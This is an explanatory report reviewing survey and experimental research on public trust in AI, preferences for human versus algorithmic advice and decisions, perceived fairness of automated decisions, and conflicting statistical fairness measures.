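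The OECD found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust in government are not necessarily more optimistic than others. Results from different surveys can be hard to compare. In the Melbourne survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that at least 65 percent of Norwegians had confidence in their government to develop and use AI, yet in the OECD survey more than 40 percent expressed low confidence in its use of AI. One reason is that Gillespie and colleagues count the middle answer on their scale, "moderate confidence", as confidence, whereas the OECD counts only answers above the midpoint. Without the moderate answers, the share of people in advanced economies who have confidence in government drops from 58 to 26 percent.

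Surveys also measure a separate kind of trust, in those who regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and includes questions on this. Stanford HAI reports that 44 percent of Americans in that survey trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively. In the Ipsos survey of the same spring, only 31 percent of Americans trusted it to regulate AI responsibly. The 13-point gap between such similar questions is a reason not to read much into small differences between polls.

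Trust in a product can also change independently of trust in AI. Japan had one of the lowest trust levels in the Melbourne survey, and the share of people there willing to rely on AI fell from 43 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2024. Yet Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), which tracks consumer brands, found that ChatGPT and Gemini had each increased their share of Japanese users by 15.5 points in a year, and that trust had risen along with use.

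### Why people use AI they don't trust

In the Melbourne survey, 66 percent of people said they intentionally used AI tools at least every few months, but only 46 percent were willing to trust the kind of AI they were asked about, so at least 20 percent used AI without being willing to trust it. In the 17 countries also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent in two years, while the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52 to 43 percent. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 24 percent of people in the United States now use AI tools "often", up from 17 percent in autumn 2025. Over a similar period, Morning Consult found Americans' views of AI becoming more negative, and the AI industry is now among the least trusted that it tracks.

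The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as use. In the Melbourne survey, 38 percent of people used AI every week, fewer than the 46 percent willing to trust it. The gap also narrows when both questions are about the same activity. Among employees, 58 percent used AI at work at least every few months and 53 percent were willing to trust it for work. People who trusted AI more also tended to use it more, with a correlation of 0.48.

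The rest of the gap has several likely explanations. People can find a tool useful without thinking it safe: 65 percent judged AI systems technically able to produce accurate and reliable output, while 52 percent judged them safe and ethically sound. Users can also keep AI for tasks where mistakes matter little, or check its output. Some feel they have no choice, and 48 percent of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work. But low stated trust doesn't guarantee careful use. Among employees who used AI, 42 percent said they at least sometimes relied on its output without evaluating it.

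Figures on AI use are mostly irrelevant for people subject to AI decisions, since they usually can't refuse the system. By the second wave of the Swiss survey, 45 percent of respondents had tried ChatGPT or used it regularly, but acceptance of AI decisions had fallen.

### Low trust and miscalibration

How much people should trust hiring AI depends on how good the systems are, and "hiring AI" covers everything from well-tested tools to useless ones. We therefore can't tell from the 42 percent alone whether people trust it too little.

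Even if we knew how well a system works, the share of people willing to trust it wouldn't show whether their expectations are accurate, because that share also depends on how good they require the system to be. Suppose everyone in a survey knows that a hiring tool picks a suitable candidate 80 times in 100. If 42 percent of them would accept 75 and the rest insist on 90, the survey will report 42 percent trust, although every respondent's expectation is exactly right. Nigerians and Finns could likewise hold identical beliefs about a diagnostic tool and still answer differently, if the alternative is a good hospital for one group and no doctor at all for the other.

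Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that the decline in employees' trust since 2022 is probably a "healthy recalibration", as people ran into AI's errors. That is possible, but the survey measured trust but not the tools' reliability. If the tools improved over those two years while trust fell, calibration could just as well have got worse.

Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024, and found that 84 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, against 44 percent of the public. The experts may well be right, but a patient can't judge a particular diagnosis from a forecast about the whole field. The patient needs to know the error rate of the system that made the diagnosis.

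We also can't infer from general attitudes how someone will react to a particular decision. About a quarter of people in the OECD survey gave neutral or "don't know" answers when asked about government AI, and the OECD cautions against treating the other answers as fully informed, stable attitudes. Respondents were also imagining a decision, without knowing its outcome or how an official would explain it. They may feel differently about a real one, for example if a supporter of government AI has a claim refused or an opponent has one approved within minutes.

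## When people choose a human over an algorithm, and when they do not

Surveys of what people think of AI usually don't cover what they would accept instead. Psychologists and economists have run experiments that offer people the same decision or advice from a human and from an algorithm. In some, people show algorithm aversion, a preference for the human over an algorithm that is at least as good. In others, they show algorithm appreciation, giving the same advice more weight if they think it comes from an algorithm. Timing explains part of the disagreement. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who popularised the term "algorithm aversion", found it in people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes, but people often have to choose before they have seen the algorithm do anything.

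### Weight of advice

When the answer to a question is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice they receive. Researchers measure how far they move with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives an estimate of 163 and settles on 152. They moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.45. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Advice from one randomly chosen person should generally get a weight of about 0.5, which means averaging the two guesses, but people typically give it only 0.30 to 0.35. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so it shows how much the advice changed the guess but not whether it made the guess more accurate.

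Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran six experiments, most of them with this measure. In the first, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then all received the same estimate, 163 pounds. It was the average of 415 earlier guesses and only one pound too low. Some participants read that it was the average of other people's estimates, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Three more experiments also varied only the description of the adviser:

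| What participants estimated | Weight of "human" advice | Weight of "algorithmic" advice |
|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' positions in the next pop chart | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much someone would like a potential date | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight (university participants) | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Logg and colleagues showed the dating experiment to 119 academic researchers, who could win money for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

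Another group in the university experiment chose their adviser, and 75 percent of them picked the algorithm over another participant. In the fifth experiment, people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus in a task about airline passengers. They chose the algorithm over another participant 88 percent of the time, but over themselves only 66 percent of the time. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be confidence in one's own judgment. The 88 percent is weaker evidence of a preference for algorithms than it seems, because participants had read that experienced analysts built the algorithm, while the other participant had no stated credentials.

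The sixth experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when both groups received algorithmic advice. This raises concern about experienced users such as benefit appeals referees, but the result comes from only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong.

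People can show algorithm appreciation and still rely on algorithms too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one random person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. The researchers judged that the person's advice deserved a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but fell further short of the weight the researchers thought it deserved.

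### Capability and personalisation

Estimating a stranger's weight is an unusually impersonal task. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to see how preferences vary across tasks. They proposed that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than humans at a task and the task doesn't seem to require attention to the individual. They expected people to prefer a human if either condition fails.

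The results fit this account. People preferred AI where both conditions held (average d = 0.27) and humans elsewhere (average d = −0.50). The statistic d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual responses vary. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, the two weights differed by 0.15 and the standard deviation was about 0.36, so d was 0.42.

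A d of 0.27 is a modest difference. If responses follow a bell curve and we randomly pick one person who judged the AI and one who judged the human, the AI gets the more favourable response about 58 times in 100. At a d of −0.50, the human gets it about 64 times in 100. Many people in both situations therefore go against the average.

The original studies mostly hadn't asked about capability and personalisation in a comparable way, so coders rated the tasks. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, forecasting a product's sales and estimating the period of a painting met both conditions. Recommending films and diagnosing skin cancer did not meet the personalisation condition, and running an experiment with human participants did not meet the capability condition.

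In a supplementary analysis, Qin and colleagues removed eight extreme results and reported results for each of the four combinations separately. The last column shows where the results of 80 percent of similar studies should fall.

| AI seems more capable | Personalisation seems necessary | Average d | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
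| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Aversion was no stronger when a task failed both conditions than when it failed one, as the account predicts. But the second row, the one that tests whether personalisation matters when AI seems capable, is based on only 27 results. The ranges are wide too, so even a study of a task that meets both conditions could easily find aversion.

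Qin and colleagues also tested whether a different pair of ratings would work as well. Thirteen coders rated on six-point scales how much logical reasoning and how much emotion each of the 93 decision contexts involved. Pairs that substituted these ratings for capability, personalisation or both did not significantly predict appreciation. This makes the original pair more convincing, but coders who like the idea of AI doing a task may also rate AI as more capable of it, so the capability ratings may partly reflect the preference they are meant to explain.

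Ratings of a task also can't show how differently the people involved may see it. MIT Sloan's article suggests that a recruiter may see ranking CVs as an impersonal job that AI does well, while applicants see their applications as very personal. The same could be true of benefit appeals, where a referee handles hundreds of files and a claimant has one. If so, users and decision subjects could disagree about a system even if they agreed on its accuracy.

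Several other factors affected the results. Appreciation was stronger:

- for physical robots than for software
- for attitudes than for behaviour
- when separate groups judged the AI and the human, rather than one group judging both
- in countries with low unemployment

Aversion was stronger in countries with more education and internet use, which fits survey findings of lower trust in richer countries. These comparisons can't show that education causes aversion, because these countries differ in many other ways.

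The studies in the meta-analysis date from 2000 to 2022, so they predate current AI models. Many participants never used a working system and were reacting to their own idea of what a computer could do. The findings are evidence about those beliefs, not about how well AI performs today. They suggest that as opinions of AI's ability improve, people should become more willing to use it for sales forecasts but remain reluctant where they want someone to consider their particular circumstances.

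### Rating advice and acting on it

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, which explains the mixed findings by the roles participants were given. Bystanders, who only assessed the advice, showed no significant preference between human and AI content, whereas decision-makers, who had to choose whether to follow it, generally preferred human advice. For example, people rated AI-generated health plans as highly as human ones, but were more likely to adopt a plan if a human recommended it.

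Logg and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, since their participants acted on the advice, often with a bonus at stake, and still favoured the algorithm. A possible reason is that decisions such as guessing a song's chart position for a chance to win $10 have little personal relevance. In the second meta-analysis, the preference for humans was weaker when a decision felt psychologically distant in this or other ways.

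Someone subject to a decision, such as a benefit claimant, has far more at stake than a bystander and, unlike a decision-maker, can't reject the AI's advice. We therefore can't assume that claimants will be as comfortable with AI as people who only rate its output.

Even when people can choose, their stated preference may not affect what they do. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people to forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, and in a second study they preferred a combination of the two. But these preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them. That depended mainly on how far the advice was from their first forecast and how confident the adviser was relative to them.

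This also conflicts with Logg and colleagues, who found that the adviser's label did change behaviour. The tasks differed, as did the information given with the advice. Participants who learn how confident an adviser is may have less need to judge its quality by whether it is human. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, point to a similar problem in research on what people do after seeing how accurate forecasts were. Studies that asked people to choose between forecasts reached the opposite conclusion from studies that measured how people used advice.

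Choosing to consult an algorithm is another separate step. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* analyses a randomised trial of algorithmic advice on prescription drug insurance, in which the consumers whose choices the advice would probably have changed most were less likely to seek it. An insurer or agency that looked only at people who opened the tool would therefore underestimate how much it could influence everyone else.

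### When a preference is a mistake

Whether it is a mistake to prefer a human or an algorithm depends on how well each performs and what the person choosing knows about this. If a patient wants only an accurate diagnosis and knows that a doctor is right 80% of the time and an AI 90%, choosing the doctor is a mistake. If both are right 80% of the time, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, and paying extra for one is a mistake. A patient who does not know these figures can only guess, so neither choice is a mistake.

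Much of the evidence is of this last kind. Participants in Logg and colleagues' first experiment didn't know how accurate the estimate of 163 pounds was. Giving it more weight when it was attributed to an algorithm improved their guesses because it happened to be nearly perfect, but would have made their guesses worse if the estimate had been poor.

People may also choose a human for reasons other than accuracy. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two sources of aversion with a simple model. Someone assessing a piece of work approves it if:

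expected quality, given the evidence and the source ≥ personal cost of accepting work from that source

A person who thinks algorithms are usually bad at a task expects lower quality from them, which lowers the left side. A dislike of using algorithms raises the right side. Precise information about quality should reduce the first kind of aversion but not the second. To test this, Antoniou had people judge whether answers to five economic questions were correct, and told them the answers came from either economists or AI chatbots. They didn't systematically favour the economists, so there was no aversion to explain. They were also only assessing the answers, a situation in which the second meta-analysis found no preference for humans.

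Medicine is the usual example of people rejecting a better algorithm, but Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*, show that researchers have overstated some of the evidence. A 2025 MIT Sloan press release, *Why our minds sometimes say no*, says that patients often prefer human doctors even when an AI is more accurate at identifying skin cancer. Pezzo and Beckstead re-examined well-known experiments by Chiara Longoni and colleagues, in which patients resisted medical AI when it was as accurate as a human provider but embraced it when it was more accurate. Papers citing the experiments had left out the second result, and a few had claimed the opposite.

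Patients in those experiments still had some aversion to AI, but better accuracy could make up for it. Accuracy figures may have a limited effect, though, since Pezzo and Beckstead note that patients who think of themselves as unusual may doubt that an average applies to them. That doubt is reasonable if the system hasn't been tested on people like them, but mistaken if it has been and works equally well.

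Aversion to algorithms can look more general than it is when studies leave out information. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, argue that some earlier studies said too little about the algorithm or described it less favourably than the human. In their first experiment, 211 British adults imagined choosing an expert or an algorithm to invest part of their income. Each option had an expected return of 3 or 21 percent, and either left the final decision to the participant or made it automatically. The average answer was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), which was not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. Across three experiments with 841 people, both control and benefits influenced the choice, and their importance differed between investing and dating. Someone who accepts a lower return to keep control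 isn't necessarily making a mistake. However, choices about imaginary money may not show how much return people would give up if the money were real.

People can also be wrong to prefer an algorithm. In *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2024), 311 participants forecast share prices 30 days ahead from a year-long chart. Before revising their forecasts, participants stated the most they would pay for advice from one source: an algorithm, financial experts or students. They bought the advice only if a randomly drawn price was no higher than that amount, so they had no reason to understate what it was worth to them.

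People were willing to pay most for the algorithm and least for the students, although the algorithm's forecasts were no better than the others. On average, no source beat repeating the last price on the chart, which everyone could see for free, and participants who bought advice ended up with less money. In the first round they had no information about accuracy, so their high bids for the algorithm were a bad guess. But the order of the bids stayed the same in a second round, after Hanaki and colleagues had shown them how their forecasts turned out. By then they had some evidence, though limited to ten share price forecasts, that the advice wasn't worth the price.

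## How fair people find automated decisions

People affected by a decision can seldom choose whether a human or an algorithm makes it, so researchers mostly ask about fairness rather than choice. On average, people find decisions made by software slightly less fair than those made by humans, but the gap varies a lot between studies and disappears or reverses under some conditions.

### The same decision with a different decision-maker

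Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short description of an imaginary situation, such as a company choosing whom to interview. Researchers write two versions that differ only in who decides, randomly give each participant one of them, and ask for a fairness rating, typically from 1 to 7. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference in the ratings must come from the change of decision-maker.

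In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, Lee (2018) gave each of 228 Americans one of four workplace scenarios. Two involved "mechanical" tasks, which people in a small pilot survey thought an algorithm would do slightly better than a manager, and two involved "human" tasks, which they thought a manager would do better.

| Decision | Type of task | Fairness if a manager decides | Fairness if an algorithm decides |
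|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance checks in a factory | Mechanical | 6.21 | 5.90 |
| Calling a café worker in for a shift | Mechanical | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| Choosing job applicants to interview | Human | 5.78 | 4.20 |
| Evaluating a call-centre worker | Human | 6.11 | 3.39 |

Participants found the algorithm less fair at the human tasks, although Lee had expected them to find it fairer because these tasks leave more room for favouritism. They wrote that a manager has the experience and authority to pick good applicants, whereas an algorithm would search for keywords and miss qualities that are hard to measure. For the mechanical tasks, many credited the algorithm with applying the same rules to everyone.

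Lee concluded that people found the manager and the algorithm equally fair at the mechanical tasks. This slightly overstates the result, because both differences favoured the manager and each comparison involved only about 60 people. The café ratings were low whether the manager or the algorithm decided, mostly because the worker had just a few hours' notice. The experiment dates from 2016, and participants pictured a keyword search, which fits the software of that time better than current language models.

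### The size of the gap

The best estimate of the gap comes from *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026), which combined 365 effect sizes from 53 studies with 24,578 participants. The studies covered decisions such as hiring and promotion. Each effect size is a correlation between the type of decision-maker and people's reactions, and a negative number means that people reacted worse to the algorithm.

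| Reaction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.13 |
| Procedural justice | −0.14 |
| Interactional justice (explanations and respectful treatment) | −0.21 |
| Trust | −0.20 |
| Attractiveness of the organisation | −0.16 |

A correlation of −0.13 is small. If one randomly chosen person judged the human version of a decision and another judged the algorithmic version, the human version would get the higher fairness rating about 57 times in 100. For interactional justice, the figure is about 62. Results also varied widely around the averages. Given the spread that Moritz and colleagues estimate, roughly three in ten fairness comparisons should favour the algorithm.

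Reactions depended on whether people received an algorithm's decision or worked with the algorithm, which is roughly the distinction between decision subjects and users. Across all reactions combined, the correlation was −0.14 for people who received the decision and −0.04 for people who worked with the algorithm. The gap was also larger when the algorithm decided alone than when it supported a human. But Moritz and colleagues found no reliable difference between interviews, screening of applications and career development. This need not contradict Lee, because people may see all three as human tasks.

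Outside the workplace, the evidence is less clear. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making*, reviewed 58 studies from several fields and found that researchers defined and measured fairness in very different ways. For example, according to Starke and colleagues' 2021 preprint, which covered 39 studies, some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" to mean which personal data an algorithm considers. Social scientists usually also mean whether the algorithm is consistent and whether someone can reverse its decisions. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about "fairness" because they measured different things.

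How fair people find automated decisions also depends on the setting. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) cites studies of traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement in which people preferred automated decisions under some conditions. Almost all the studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed come from Western democracies, so the gap in perceived fairness between human and automated decisions may well be different elsewhere.

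### Individual consideration and reasons

One explanation for the gap is that people doubt whether software considers their particular circumstances. In Lee's café scenario, some participants objected that the algorithm would not know how far the worker had to travel or what plans he had made. In studies of hiring and lay-offs, Newman and colleagues (2020) found that people thought algorithms reduced candidates to numbers and could not put information in context. *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) reports that this made the decisions seem less fair.

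If this explanation is right, telling people how a decision follows from the facts of their case should help automated decisions most. Henning and Langenbach, of the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, tested this with 4,250 German adults who were representative of the population by age, gender and education. Everyone read about three requests to public authorities:

- an Afghan asylum seeker wants to move from a centre in Cologne to one in Hamburg, closer to his sister
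- a mother wants a place for her daughter at one of three bilingual daycare centres near their home
- a graduate in business psychology wants to join a master's programme in psychology

Participants then read the authority's letter. For about half of them, an official had signed it. For the rest, it stated that the decision was entirely automated, and there was no signature. Each participant also saw one of five kinds of reasons. In the daycare case, where the authority could not offer a place, the letters gave these reasons:

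- **None:** only the refusal.
- **Empty:** the authority allocates places under the applicable regulations.
- **General rule:** allocation depends on the capacity of the chosen centres.
- **Counterfactual:** the general rule, plus a statement that the mother could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.
- **Causal:** the general rule, plus a statement that the centres she chose have no free places.

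Participants rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the applicant was treated, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings into a score from 1 to 7. The table compares each letter's score with the score for a human decision without reasons. The figures come from their statistical model, which adjusts for participants' age, gender, education and parenthood.

| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision | Gap |
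|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| Empty | +0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| General rule | +0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Counterfactual | +0.74 | +0.53 | 0.21 |
| Causal | +0.82 | +0.64 | 0.19 |

Giving reasons about the individual case raised the fairness score of human decisions by about 0.8 points and that of automated decisions by about 1.2, so the gap shrank by more than half. An automated decision with individual reasons also scored higher than a human decision with only a general rule. An agency worried about perceived fairness may therefore gain more from explaining its decisions than from having a human make them. But Henning and Langenbach note that some jurisdictions, including Germany, exempt automated decisions from the usual duty to give reasons.

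The remaining gap depended on the request. For the master's programme, it practically closed, to 0.06 points with causal reasons and 0.08 with counterfactual ones. For the asylum seeker, it was 0.18 and 0.22. Henning and Langenbach count this gap as closed too because it was not statistically significant, but it was about as large as the average across all three requests. For daycare, the gap fell from 0.63 without reasons to 0.26 with causal reasons and 0.36 with counterfactual ones, and both were still significant.

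These results fit the idea that people doubt whether software has considered their case. However, the experiment did not measure that doubt, and the individual reasons also made the letters more informative, which could explain the results too. The cases were also fairly simple, with clear criteria that led directly to the decision. Henning and Langenbach caution that reasons may work differently when a decision requires discretion, and that some machine-learning systems cannot provide an accurate account of what caused a decision.

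### The chance to be heard

People may also find an automated decision unfair because they had no say in it. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen and colleagues, 2022), cited by Henning and Langenbach, reports an experiment in which a right to a hearing made automated legal decisions seem fairer. In the meta-analysis, reactions were also worse among people who had no opportunity to provide input than among those who worked with an algorithm. But the two groups differed in other ways too, since many of those who worked with an algorithm were human resources professionals with nothing personal at stake.

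Having a say can also mean having a chance to win over the decision-maker. Claudy and colleagues asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies, one where an experienced manager chose whom to hire and one where an AI did. On average, participants thought the AI would be more impartial. Even so, 77 percent preferred the manager for their own application, and participants generally thought they had a better chance of getting the job with the manager. One worried that a machine would not take their charm into account.

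People sometimes prefer a human decision-maker for reasons other than fairness. For example, an applicant who charms a manager into hiring them benefits from a human decision, but the other applicants could reasonably call that decision unfair.

We can't tell from research on hearings whether claimants will feel heard in Nevada, where they speak to a human referee but software drafts the ruling. The answer may depend on whether they think their testimony affected the draft.

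### Decisions for and against oneself

People generally judge a decision as fairer when it goes their way. In six experiments with 2,794 participants, Choi and Chao (*For Me or Against Me?*, 2024) found that this effect is weaker when an AI makes the decision.

In one study, 421 Americans imagined a dispute with a colleague over who deserved credit for a project. Either a human resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute, and the participant either received a bonus or did not. Participants then rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was. Those who did not get the bonus rated the manager 2.35 points out of 7 lower than those who did, but rated the AI only 1.51 points lower. The AI scored 0.53 points higher than the manager among participants who did not get the bonus, with no reliable difference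 among those who did.

An experiment with 177 business students in Asia produced a similar result. In another scenario, the participant had caused a car accident while speeding on the way to cover a colleague's shift. People saw the AI as fairer, which made them more willing to accept dismissal, but not more willing to accept a three-month suspension or a decision to impose no penalty. Choi and Chao repeated this experiment with 638 people outside the United States, mostly Europeans and Africans, and again found the effect only for dismissal.

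In three experiments on financial decisions, Miazek and Bocian (2025, *When AI is fairer than humans*) found that people judged outcomes as fairer when they benefited from them, but this bias was weaker when an AI made the decision than when a human did. Miazek and Bocian attribute the difference to people liking AI less and seeing less of a mind in it.

These findings seem to conflict with the Max Planck experiment, where people read about a refusal and still rated the human decision as fairer. Three differences between the experiments could explain this:

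- **Whose decision it was.** Choi and Chao's participants imagined losing something themselves, while the German participants read about someone else.
- **What the AI considered.** Choi and Chao's scenarios stated that the AI would take into account the person's past behaviour and similar cases, which may have removed the worry about individual consideration.
- **What researchers meant by fairness.** Two of the three words on Choi and Chao's scale, "lack of bias" and "impartial", describe a quality that people already tend to associate with AI. Henning and Langenbach asked about the outcome and the applicant's treatment.

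The last difference is a reason not to conclude that AI makes bad news feel fairer in every sense, because someone may think an AI was impartial but still treated them badly.

### Suspicion of human bias

If people see AI as more impartial, they should value it most when they suspect that a human would be biased against them. Claudy and colleagues tested this with 369 people, using decisions about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans. Participants chose between a human who favoured certain demographic groups and a computer program designed to ignore demographic characteristics. The share who chose the human was 63 percent when the bias would help them, 19 percent when it would hurt them, and 37 percent when they didn't know which way it would go.

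The preference for humans reversed, but the experiment's design made this very likely. Participants were told that the human was biased and the program was not, which a real applicant would rarely know. They were also asked which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to get the job or the loan, so they could answer by judging which gave them the better chance, without considering fairness.

Another experiment by Claudy and colleagues used a subtler hint of prejudice. 318 people imagined being a shop manager whom others in the industry either respected or looked down on, then chose whether a human or an AI would interview them for a new job. The AI was chosen by 41 percent of those who imagined being looked down on, compared with 19 percent of those who imagined being respected. Most people still chose the human even when they had reason to expect prejudice.

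In a further experiment by Chao and Choi (2026), participants who read a reminder that AI can reproduce human biases no longer saw AI as more impartial than people. They also reacted to bad news in the same way whether a person or an AI had made the decision. AI's advantage after a bad outcome therefore seems to depend on a belief in its impartiality, which a short text can change. Checking whether that belief is correct for a given system requires measuring the system's decisions.

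### Imagined decisions and real ones

The main objection to this research is that almost all of it measures reactions to imaginary decisions. Someone who reads about a lost bonus hasn't lost any money, and may give the answer that seems sensible rather than react as they would in real life. Only three of the studies in the meta-analysis by Moritz and colleagues were field experiments. Lee defends the method by citing research in which people's behaviour in scenarios was consistent with their behaviour in real situations. She also wrote her scenarios about a third person, because participants then feel less pressure to give socially acceptable answers. That may make their answers more honest, but it also makes the exercise less like being the subject of a decision.

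In one of Choi and Chao's experiments, the decision had a real but minor consequence. They asked 218 students to click on dots as they appeared on a screen and told them that either an AI or a research assistant would assess their practice round. They then told every student, regardless of score, that their performance was unsatisfactory and that they had to complete five more rounds. Students rated the AI as fairer than the assistant, and those who saw the decision-maker as fairer tended to do better in the final round.

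This result suggests that people find AI fairer after bad news even when the bad news is real rather than imagined. But a few extra minutes of clicking is much less serious than losing a job or a benefit. The link between perceived fairness and performance is also weaker evidence than the difference in ratings, because the researchers randomized the decision-maker but not how fair each student found it. Students rated fairness only after the final round, so doing well might have led them to give higher ratings.

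Evidence from education points the other way. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* describes research in which students could not reliably tell whether a human or an AI had graded their undergraduate essays. Their confidence in the scores dropped noticeably once they learned that the scores came from AI. Students may doubt that an AI can judge an essay, whereas counting clicks is close to what Lee would call a mechanical task. The direction of the gap therefore seems to depend on the task, even when the decision is about people's own work.

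Vignettes probably exaggerate how much people notice the decision-maker. Lee put the word "computer" in bold, and Henning and Langenbach's automated letters opened with a statement that no human had been involved. A real claimant may skim past that statement or never receive one, and will probably care far more about the result than about who decided it. Even in Choi and Chao's bonus experiment, where participants had no money at stake, the outcome affected the manager's fairness rating more than four times as much as replacing the manager with an AI affected the rating after bad news.

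## Whether perceived fairness tracks actual fairness

Fairness ratings can change with the decision-maker, the outcome or the wording of a letter, even when the decision stays the same. Researchers need a measure of equal treatment to find out whether the ratings also reflect how a system treats different groups. Several such measures exist, and a system can meet one but fail another.

### Two measures that can conflict

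Suppose a benefit agency uses a tool to decide 200 applications, 100 each from groups A and B. In group A, 60 applicants are entitled to the benefit, and in group B, 30 are. These proportions are the groups' base rates.

One measure, equal selection rates (or demographic parity), requires the tool to approve the same share of each group. Another, equal error rates (or equalised odds), requires it to refuse the same share of entitled people, and approve the same share of unentitled people, in each group.

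| Tool | Group | Approved | Entitled but refused | Not entitled but approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 58 of 100 | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| First | B | 34 of 100 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Second | A | 46 of 100 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| Second | B | 46 of 100 | 0 of 30 (0%) | 16 of 70 (23%) |

The first tool has equal error rates but unequal selection rates. The second has equal selection rates. It approves 46 people in each group and makes the fewest mistakes possible with those numbers, but it refuses 23 percent of the entitled people in group A and none in group B.

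A better tool wouldn't remove the conflict. A group's approval rate is:

base rate × share of entitled people approved + (1 − base rate) × share of other people approved

If error rates are equal, each of these shares is the same in both groups. The gap in approval rates is then the gap in base rates times the gap between the two shares. For the first tool, that is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 percentage points. Approval rates would be equal only if the base rates were equal or the tool approved entitled people at the same rate as everyone else, which would make it useless.

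Someone who calls the first tool unfair because group B gets fewer approvals is therefore right by one measure and wrong by the other. The base rates may also be misleading. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a risk score for American defendants. In the data it describes, police rearrested 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of White defendants. Some of that difference may reflect where police patrol rather than who commits crimes. If so, a tool with equal error rates when checked against arrests could still be unfair.

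### Whether people notice unequal treatment

Bias should be easiest to see when the base rates are equal and a system fails both measures. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) created such a case in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*. They showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, five men and five women, with a prediction of whether each would repay. Four of the men and four of the women repaid. In the biased version, the predictions were right for every man, but every woman was predicted to default. In the unbiased version, the same number of mistakes was split equally between men and women. Participants learned the true outcome after each prediction, and believed the predictions came from either a credit analyst or a statistical model.

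Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst for identical predictions, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also rated the biased analyst about the same as the unbiased model. When Mok and colleagues asked for any thoughts at the end, only 12 people clearly mentioned unfairness, and at least two of them had seen the unbiased version. Two others, who had seen the analyst reject every woman, praised the analyst as fair.

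More people may have noticed the bias without writing about it. Mok and colleagues found that after the first mistake, fairness ratings fell further for the biased model than for the biased analyst, which they interpret as harsher judgement of algorithmic bias. But one wrongly rejected woman doesn't reveal a pattern, so the early drop is weak evidence that people had noticed the bias. Real disparities are usually smaller than the one in this study, and a loan applicant sees one decision rather than ten.

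People can also misread bias when a chart displays it. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans to make imaginary parole decisions. In one condition, participants saw an AI recommendation and a chart of the AI's simulated racial bias. Even after watching a video on how to read the chart, participants correctly identified the amount of bias only 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent of the time.

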